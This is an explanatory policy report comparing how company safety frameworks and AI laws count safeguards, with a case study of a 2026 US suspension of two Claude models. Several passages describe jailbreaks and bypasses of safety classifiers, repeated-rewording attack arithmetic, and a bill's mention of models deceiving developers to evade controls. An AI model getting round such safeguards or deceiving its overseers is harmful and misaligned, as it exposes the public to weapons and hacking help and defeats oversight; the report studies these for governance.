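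OpenAI's later account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives combined safeguards a larger role. It describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas version 2 made the group responsible for assessing the safeguards on each covered deployment. The blog post is a summary and may be loosely worded, but if the wording is deliberate, OpenAI has given itself more discretion.

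OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on the computing thresholds written into law. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as its main way of managing the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's looser link

Anthropic's policy used to consist of if-then rules. A Capability Threshold determined when the company had to strengthen its protections, and Required Safeguards set the standard those protections had to meet. One threshold, as METR quotes it, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, its third tier of protection.

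The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were sufficiently far from the existing thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only once the company had "implemented" the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Safeguards did not affect whether a model crossed a threshold, and promised safeguards could not satisfy the rule.

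The standard for safeguards was easier to change than the capability threshold. Anthropic's version history lists a May 2025 change that widened the group of company insiders whom ASL-3 security does not have to stop. A model that crossed the same capability threshold would require less protection under the policy after this change than before it. Anyone who checks only whether a company has kept its thresholds would miss the change.

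Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the fixed link between capability thresholds and safeguards. A table still identifies capability thresholds that call for heightened mitigations, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on published Risk Reports, in which it weighs a model's capabilities and its active mitigations together.

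GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a qualified defence of the change. On balance, the research institute prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it won't follow in practice. It thinks the update's value will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. The preference for honesty is fair, because a pledge that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort. But if Anthropic had deployed a model past a threshold without ASL-3 safeguards under the old rules, anyone could have pointed to the sentence it had broken. Outsiders would find it much harder to contradict an overall judgement that risk is low.

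The new approach also changes how much the rating matters. Good safeguards cannot lower a model's measured capability under this policy, but Anthropic acknowledged when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that they can reduce the effort put into measuring it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines these as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", as quoted by METR. To set them, the company assesses inherent risk by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Once a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind applies mitigations and reviews a safety case before an external launch. This second assessment covers residual risk, because a safety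 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's inherent-risk step requires estimates of harm as well as tests of the model's skill. The first level for weapons requires that the model give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed, so the company has to estimate both before accounting for any safeguards. Two careful evaluators could disagree about those estimates even if they agreed on the test results.

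METR lists Google DeepMind as one of seven companies that commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing. This is a better standard than the one Google followed for Gemini 1.5, when it reported results with safeguards on.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, has a similar starting point. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios Meta has identified. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. The high and moderate levels depend on how much a model would help bring about such a scenario.

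Safeguards then affect the risk level a model is assigned. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and "cannot be mitigated". If a model reaches the high level, Meta withholds release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. The limit for release therefore applies to residual risk. A model that could significantly help with a catastrophic attack with its safeguards off could still be released if Meta judges that the safeguards prevent this. The word "uniquely" also allows the release of a dangerous model that adds nothing to what other tools already make possible. For an open-weight release, safeguards should get little credit.

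xAI goes further and measures the safeguarded system directly. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, the criterion for deployment is that the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A model could know everything an expert in such weapons knows and pass, as long as it declined more than 95% of the time.

Repetition makes that weaker than it sounds. Suppose a system answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within the limit, and an attacker rewords the same question 50 times. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one answer would be:

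1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, and xAI could ban the account long before the fiftieth try. But a skilled attacker would choose better wordings than those in the test. A low answer rate on a fixed set of queries is decent evidence about casual misuse but poor evidence about the few people these thresholds are meant to address.

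xAI's criterion does have one real advantage, which is that it contains a number. Someone with the same queries and access to the system could check whether xAI had met it. The company undercuts this by introducing its thresholds and metrics as ones that it "may utilize". The Meta and xAI texts also date from 2025, and either company may have changed its rules since.

### What the independent gradings found

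The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 51%.

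Their standard describes fairly precisely how a framework should count safeguards. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses one indicator for danger and another for the strength of its safeguards. If the danger indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching one. In a made-up example, if a helpful-only model can guide novices through most steps of making a pathogen, expert attackers must fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. The company has to justify the pairing with a risk model, and stop if it cannot reach the safeguard level.

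All twelve companies scored below 25% on the first step, defining the risk they will tolerate. They often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of a measurable limit. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets its acceptable risk implicitly when it picks its safeguards. For Astra, for example, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the only way to find out what it considers sufficient is to see what it releases.

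The median score for risk treatment, the part of the assessment that includes safeguards, was 21%. Companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders can't judge whether the response is adequate before a model crosses the threshold. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while each company truthfully claims to be no worse than the rest. OpenAI tries to guard against this by promising, in its clause on rivals, to stay more protective than the other developer. That would slow such a decline but probably not prevent it.

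The scores reflect only what companies wrote, so a company with excellent filters and a vague document scores badly. The benchmark builds on an earlier proposal by a team that included one of the graders, Siméon Campos, so it favours frameworks that resemble that proposal. The assessment also came before Anthropic's version 3.0, so the top score went to an earlier version that linked thresholds to safeguards more firmly than the current one does.

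The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades company conduct more broadly in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. That is consistent with SaferAI's view that the industry has a lot left to do, but an overall grade cannot show whether a framework counts safeguards at the right step.

Both exercises depend largely on what companies disclose. In all five frameworks compared here, the developer judges its own safeguards. OpenAI's framework provides for outside stress tests when the company thinks a deployment warrants them and good testers are available, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

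| Company and text | What the threshold measures | When safeguards count | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Capability, tested with almost no refusals | After the rating: before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical | The Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Capability | In an overall judgement of risk; the fixed pairing of thresholds and safeguards is now a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic |
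| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Capability that would bring heightened risk without mitigations | After a model reaches the level, in a safety case before external launch | Google DeepMind's own governance bodies |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Help towards a catastrophic scenario | In the level that decides release, because mitigations can lower it from high to moderate | Meta |
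| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Share of restricted queries that the system answers | In the measurement itself, which xAI takes with safeguards on | xAI |

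## How AI laws and bills treat safeguards

A developer that writes its own safety framework can decide which safeguards count and later change that decision. A law can remove this discretion only if legislators decide which safeguards count, and many have not. Most AI laws and bills set coverage by the computing power used in training, which safeguards such as filters don't reduce. They then set standards of varying strictness for how safe the developer must make the model. Two texts, a revoked American executive order and the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, address safeguards directly when defining which models are covered, and neither lets safeguards take a model out of coverage.

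### Early American definitions

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was a model that made it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous capabilities.

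Even without the sentence on safeguards, the phrase about easy modification would have covered many of the same models, so refusal training alone would probably not have kept a dangerous model outside the definition. The sentence on safeguards mattered more for classifiers and access limits, which don't change the model itself.

The order addressed safeguards later, in its reporting requirements. Developers had to describe the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour, and the measures they had taken in response. The order set no release standard, so a good filter could improve a company's report but did not exempt it from reporting. In practice the definition had little effect on which models were covered, because until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations,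 or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 began with a similar idea but attached more consequences to it. The version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable harms, such as a mass-casualty weapons attack, that would be much harder to cause without a model covered by the bill. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that it could reasonably exclude such a capability, after allowing for a safety margin and later modification of the model. Refusal training would not have qualified a model for this exemption, because the experts could remove it, but a model that had never learned the dangerous material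 might have qualified.

Later versions of SB 1047 dropped the exemption and the term "hazardous capability". They defined covered models by computing power and training cost, and required developers to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safeguards could help a developer meet that duty but could not exempt it from the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. In the terms of ISO/IEC Guide 51, he wanted coverage to depend on exposure as well as hazard.

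### Rebutting the EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

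Annex XIII lists the criteria for a Commission decision, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. None of the criteria concerns filters or refusals. Access limits could have a small effect, since a model offered only to a few vetted partners reaches fewer users than one on general release.

A provider whose model meets the presumption must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the provider can then argue that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". On the wording alone, a provider could try to describe refusal training, or even a classifier, as one of those characteristics.

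The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider to contest a model's classification as posing systemic risk by trying to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider may not rely on mitigations for this, whether implemented or planned. The Commission reasons that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. Once the model is classified, the provider can use the same mitigations to meet that duty under Article 55.

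The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 52 differently. A provider could argue that the article refers to a model that does not *present* systemic risks, which people ordinarily take to mean the risk left after precautions. But the Act as a whole better supports the Commission's reading. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and its duty to mitigate would make little sense if the duty stopped applying to a model once its risks were mitigated.

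A provider can submit benchmark results, including forecasts based on smaller models, to rebut the presumption. The Commission also wants details such as the model's architecture, parameter count and training methods, and how the provider selected its data. Data filtering can therefore support a claim of low capability, but a filter on outputs cannot. Data filtering would rarely be enough, because the comparison is with the most advanced models generally, and a leading model trained without virology data would still be among them.

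The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially. These rules limit what a provider can gain from a weak or premature claim.

The Commission expects providers to estimate total computing power before they start the main training run, so notification can come while most deployment safeguards are still only planned. The guidelines also treat everything a provider builds from one main training run as a single model throughout its life. On that reading, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have the same classification despite their different filters.

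The EU test depends partly on how a model compares with other models, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A provider could eventually argue that its model had fallen behind the frontier and no longer belonged in the class, even though the model could do as much harm as on the day of its release. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this problem.

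### Where the EU counts safeguards

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

The Code's commitments, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, require companies that sign it to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it. Companies must also put safety mitigations in place along the model's entire lifecycle so that the risk is acceptable. The criteria therefore apply to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with dangerous capabilities can go on sale if its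 safeguards are good enough, though it still counts as a model with systemic risk.

Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off.

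The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Suppose, for example, that a company will accept one successful misuse in 1,000 serious attempts, and its filters let through one in 2,000 during testing. The filters pass if the company trusts that result, but if it assumes that real attackers will succeed five times as often as its testers, the expected rate is one in 400 and the filters fail. Such a margin gives existing safeguards some credit while allowing for what the tests missed.

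METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) applies the Code to an imaginary developer. For cyber attacks, a model reaches a risk tier when, with proper elicitation, it can solve half of the offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must protect the weights against most malicious attackers before it develops such a model. Before external deployment, it must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber capabilities. Outside evaluators also receive versions of the model with minimal safety mitigations, unless the developer can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. METR therefore separates the capability test from the decision about safeguards, though it cautions that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers.

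The EU AI Act takes planned safeguards into account in enforcement. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to add mitigations, or can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 also allows the provider to offer commitments to mitigate the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and "declare that there are no further grounds for action". The model's classification does not change, so the Commission can still monitor whether the safeguards work.

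### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses mainly on disclosure, replacing SB 1047's approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and neither threshold depends on safeguards.

Its definition of "catastrophic risk" is closer to residual risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must play one of several roles in the incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Because the definition concerns what the developer does with the model, a deployment with strong safeguards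 could pose less catastrophic risk than an open release of the same weights.

The definition determines what a developer's published framework has to address, not which developers are covered. A large developer must explain how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations in response, and how it reviews their adequacy before deployment or extensive internal use. This order, with capabilities first and safeguards second, resembles the one in OpenAI's framework.

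SB 53 doesn't require developers to test capabilities with safeguards off, and it sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Even xAI's framework, which tests the system with safeguards on, might satisfy the law if xAI published and followed it.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safeguards would have counted under that test because they affect how risky a deployment is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Safeguards still don't affect what the act covers, but the amendments removed a standard the state could have used to reject bad ones.

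The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. The federal bill would block states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, how safeguards are treated in these areas would depend largely on the federal wording.

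### From computing power to adequate mitigation

S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have set a much stricter release standard than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were accessible to users in the United States and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Safeguards would not have affected whether a model was covered, except that a developer could have avoided coverage by keeping the model from American users altogether.

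Before deployment, developers would have had to test how much the model raised the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, compared with what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. The availability of one covered model therefore could not make another appear less risky, although the availability of weaker open models still could. A new office in the Commerce Department could have reviewed whether the model "has incorporated sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. It could have prohibited deployment if the risks were "insufficiently mitigated", and anyone who knowingly deployed the model anyway could have faced up to ten years in prison. The word "incorporated" suggests that developers would have needed to have the safeguards already built.

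The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, starts from the same computing threshold. It counts computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

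A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The aim would be to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. A company might argue that its strong safeguards keep it from presenting such a risk, but the Under Secretary could not exempt it individually, because the thresholds apply to every developer. The ban on lowering them is a weakness because advances in algorithmic efficiency, which the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider, let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

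Once covered, a large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it will assess whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that testers should assess the capability before safeguards are applied, because a capability behind a filter could still cause a catastrophe if the filter failed. The framework has to address mitigation separately, and a third party has to assess both whether the model will exceed the thresholds and whether the mitigation is effective.

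Like California's law, the bill defines catastrophic risk by what a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to, so a developer could argue that a capability blocked by its safeguards poses no such risk. Obernolte's earlier discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was less open to that argument because it referred simply to deaths or damage "as a result of a frontier model" doing something dangerous. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could settle the matter by requiring tests with safeguards off.

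The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also deals only partly with the rising baseline. It leaves out information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model. A new model's answer to a weapons question therefore isn't excluded just because an open-weight model gives the same answer. But a neighbouring clause covers help with weapons only if the assistance "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anyone can get such help from an open-weight model.

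Safeguards get full credit when an outside body judges whether they are adequate. Very large developers must hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses whether they have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, the test is:

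anticipated benefits > (chance of catastrophe with safeguards in place) × (size of the harm)

Suppose that, without safeguards, a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $20 billion. If its anticipated benefits are worth $10 billion, safeguards have to cut the chance to below 1%. If the benefits are worth $30 billion, the model passes with no safeguards at all. Unlike a fixed limit on risk, this standard allows weaker safeguards when a model is expected to be more useful. A real assessor would struggle to estimate any of these quantities.

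The bill also takes planned safeguards into account. After an assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrective actions it "has taken or intends to take". The verification organisation must then give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. A developer could therefore receive a favourable opinion for a filter it has not yet installed.

Several provisions limit the damage if the developer doesn't follow through. The verification organisation must file a new report if it finds that one of the developer's statements is no longer accurate. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to see whether the developer has made the corrections. These checks come after the opinion, and the bill doesn't require developers to wait for them before releasing a model. It also doesn't directly forbid a company from releasing a model that fails the mitigation standard,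 though later regulations could make corrective action mandatory. Its main power to stop a model is the emergency order.

The July bill also requires less reporting on safeguards than the June draft did. The draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a "critical safety incident". The bill instead lists theft of or tampering with the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer that discovered a universal jailbreak would probably have had to report it under the draft, but might not have to under the bill unless the jailbreak led to one of the listed incidents. The draft's wording was too broad, since it covered even a filter missing one bad request. But a regulator who approves models because of their safeguards needs to know when those safeguards stop working, so a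 narrower duty to report serious failures would have been better than none.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill does not expressly say whether to judge the risk before or after safeguards.

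The rest of the text suggests that it should be judged with the safeguards that are already in place. The Secretary makes a finding about an activity, and a filtered deployment is a different activity from an unfiltered one. An order can depend on the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures", so the Secretary could allow a model to run with a particular filter and forbid it without one. Verification organisations must also refer a model to the Secretary when it fails the mitigation standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so someone has to consider the mitigation before a referral.

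The Secretary could still act against a developer whose product has good filters, because the Secretary's authority covers internal use and development, where the filters may not be running, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes storage of a model. If the weights were poorly protected, the Secretary could treat the chance of theft as the danger, even if the public version reliably refused harmful requests.

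Promised safeguards matter less at this point. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to cure the problem, but can skip this if the risk is too urgent. A plan to write a better classifier may not count as a cure. Plans matter more when a developer wants an order lifted. The Secretary has to rescind the order if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk once it resumed. If the product is offline, the Secretary has to judge safeguards that are not yet protecting any users. A careful Secretary would want to see them built and tested first, and could write that condition into the order.

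The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it appears to. The *risk* has to be present or impending, and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a chance today would qualify even if the harm were years away. Courts might well read the section more narrowly because the orders are so severe. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model.

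Orders would also be temporary. A provisional order generally lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding based on current facts, and would therefore have to consider improved safeguards each time. The developer can request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing these risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. Those methods would be the best place to require separate results with and without safeguards.

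Section 8 would become the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the government's use of other powers for that purpose, such as the export-control directive it applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

| Text | Status | Do safeguards affect coverage? | Where safeguards count |
|---|---|---|---|
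| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, January 2025 | No, by express wording | In reports to the government |
| SB 1047, as introduced | Governor vetoed a later version, September 2024 | No; the main exemption depended on capability after modification | In the developer's safety duties |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed, January 2025 | No, apart from keeping the model away from US users | In a review that could block deployment |
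| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | In force | No; the guidelines reject both existing and planned mitigations | In the duty to reduce risk, and in commitments that the Commission makes binding |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | No; computing power and revenue decide | In the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | No | In the developer's own framework |
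| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | No; computing power, revenue and spending decide | In outside assessments, which can consider planned corrections, and probably in emergency orders |

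## The 2026 US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model that was already on the market, although Congress had passed no law on when officials may do that. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 both ran on the restricted model, so the case bears directly on whether officials judge a trained model or the product with its safeguards. Officials never published a rule that would settle this. The available evidence comes from two letters that reporters saw, some public remarks, unnamed sources and Anthropic's own account.

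### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, to everyone. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 hands requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when they involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no handover. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

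With safeguards off, the model was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. In one test, Anthropic gave each model known crashes in Firefox and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 produced one in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. That put it roughly level with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to selected defenders since April. Anthropic reported no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers consistently fired, leaving it roughly level with Opus 4.8.

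The safeguards did well in most tests. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak, although participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. However, one outside firm spent five days adapting an earlier method and got a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's to exploit a Firefox flaw. AISI had also made progress within days. Anthropic claimed only that the classifiers should survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

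### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the release, at 1:15 p.m., administration officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

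Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Using one to control access to a model was new. A Biden-era measure had restricted the export of certain models' weights, but Fable 5 users receive only answers that have passed through the filters, not the weights.

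The government did not publish its reasons. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both reports can be true if Lutnick named the legal risk without giving facts about the models.

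Anthropic was the first to publicly link the directive to a jailbreak. It later said that Amazon researchers had reported a partial weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Others supported the link, but none in an official document. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that he had refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this. Several people told the New York Times that a message from Amazon's chief executive had influenced the White House most.

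### Anthropic's case for Fable 5

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company argued that its safeguards, together with monitoring, brought Fable 5's risk down to about that of models already in use. This is an argument from residual risk, and it depends on how often an attacker gets past the safeguards. The Firefox results can illustrate why. If *p* is the chance that an attacker gets through, and a blocked attacker falls back on Opus 4.8, then:

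chance of a working exploit = (1 − *p*) × 8.8% + *p* × 88.4%

At *p* = 5% the result is about 13%, not far above Opus 4.8 alone, and at *p* = 50% it is about 49%. Anthropic's tests suggest that *p* is low for casual attackers, who would probably find Fable 5 harder to misuse than its predecessors. The tests are much less reassuring about skilled teams with weeks to work, such as the foreign intelligence services that Lutnick reportedly had in mind in his letter.

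Anthropic's second argument was that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a small bypass may let through only those. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that three weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

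Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but has some outside support. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the research, said the research did not describe a jailbreak.

The company also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would practically stop. That seems right, given that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. Such a standard would amount to leaving safeguards out of the threshold, because no existing safeguard could meet it. Some narrow weaknesses may still be intolerable, and the government could have asked what this one exposed and how much worse that was than what other models offered.

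### How the restrictions ended

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach the wrong people (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026). Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees.

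The version with fewer filters therefore returned first. That makes sense only if Lutnick counted control over who uses a model as a safeguard, and here gave it more weight than control over what the model will answer.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5 that targets the reported weakness. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He did not give a test result or a standard the model had met.

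Whether the lifting came with conditions is unclear. In the 26 June letter Lutnick mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Four days later Anthropic announced that it would:

- give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- report significant jailbreaks quickly
- contribute staff and computing power to joint research
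- help develop a voluntary industry standard

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, which partly continued earlier work, and did not call them terms of the release. Anthropic installed the new classifier before Fable 5 returned. The rest were promises, and nothing published shows that the government could enforce them or would reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them.

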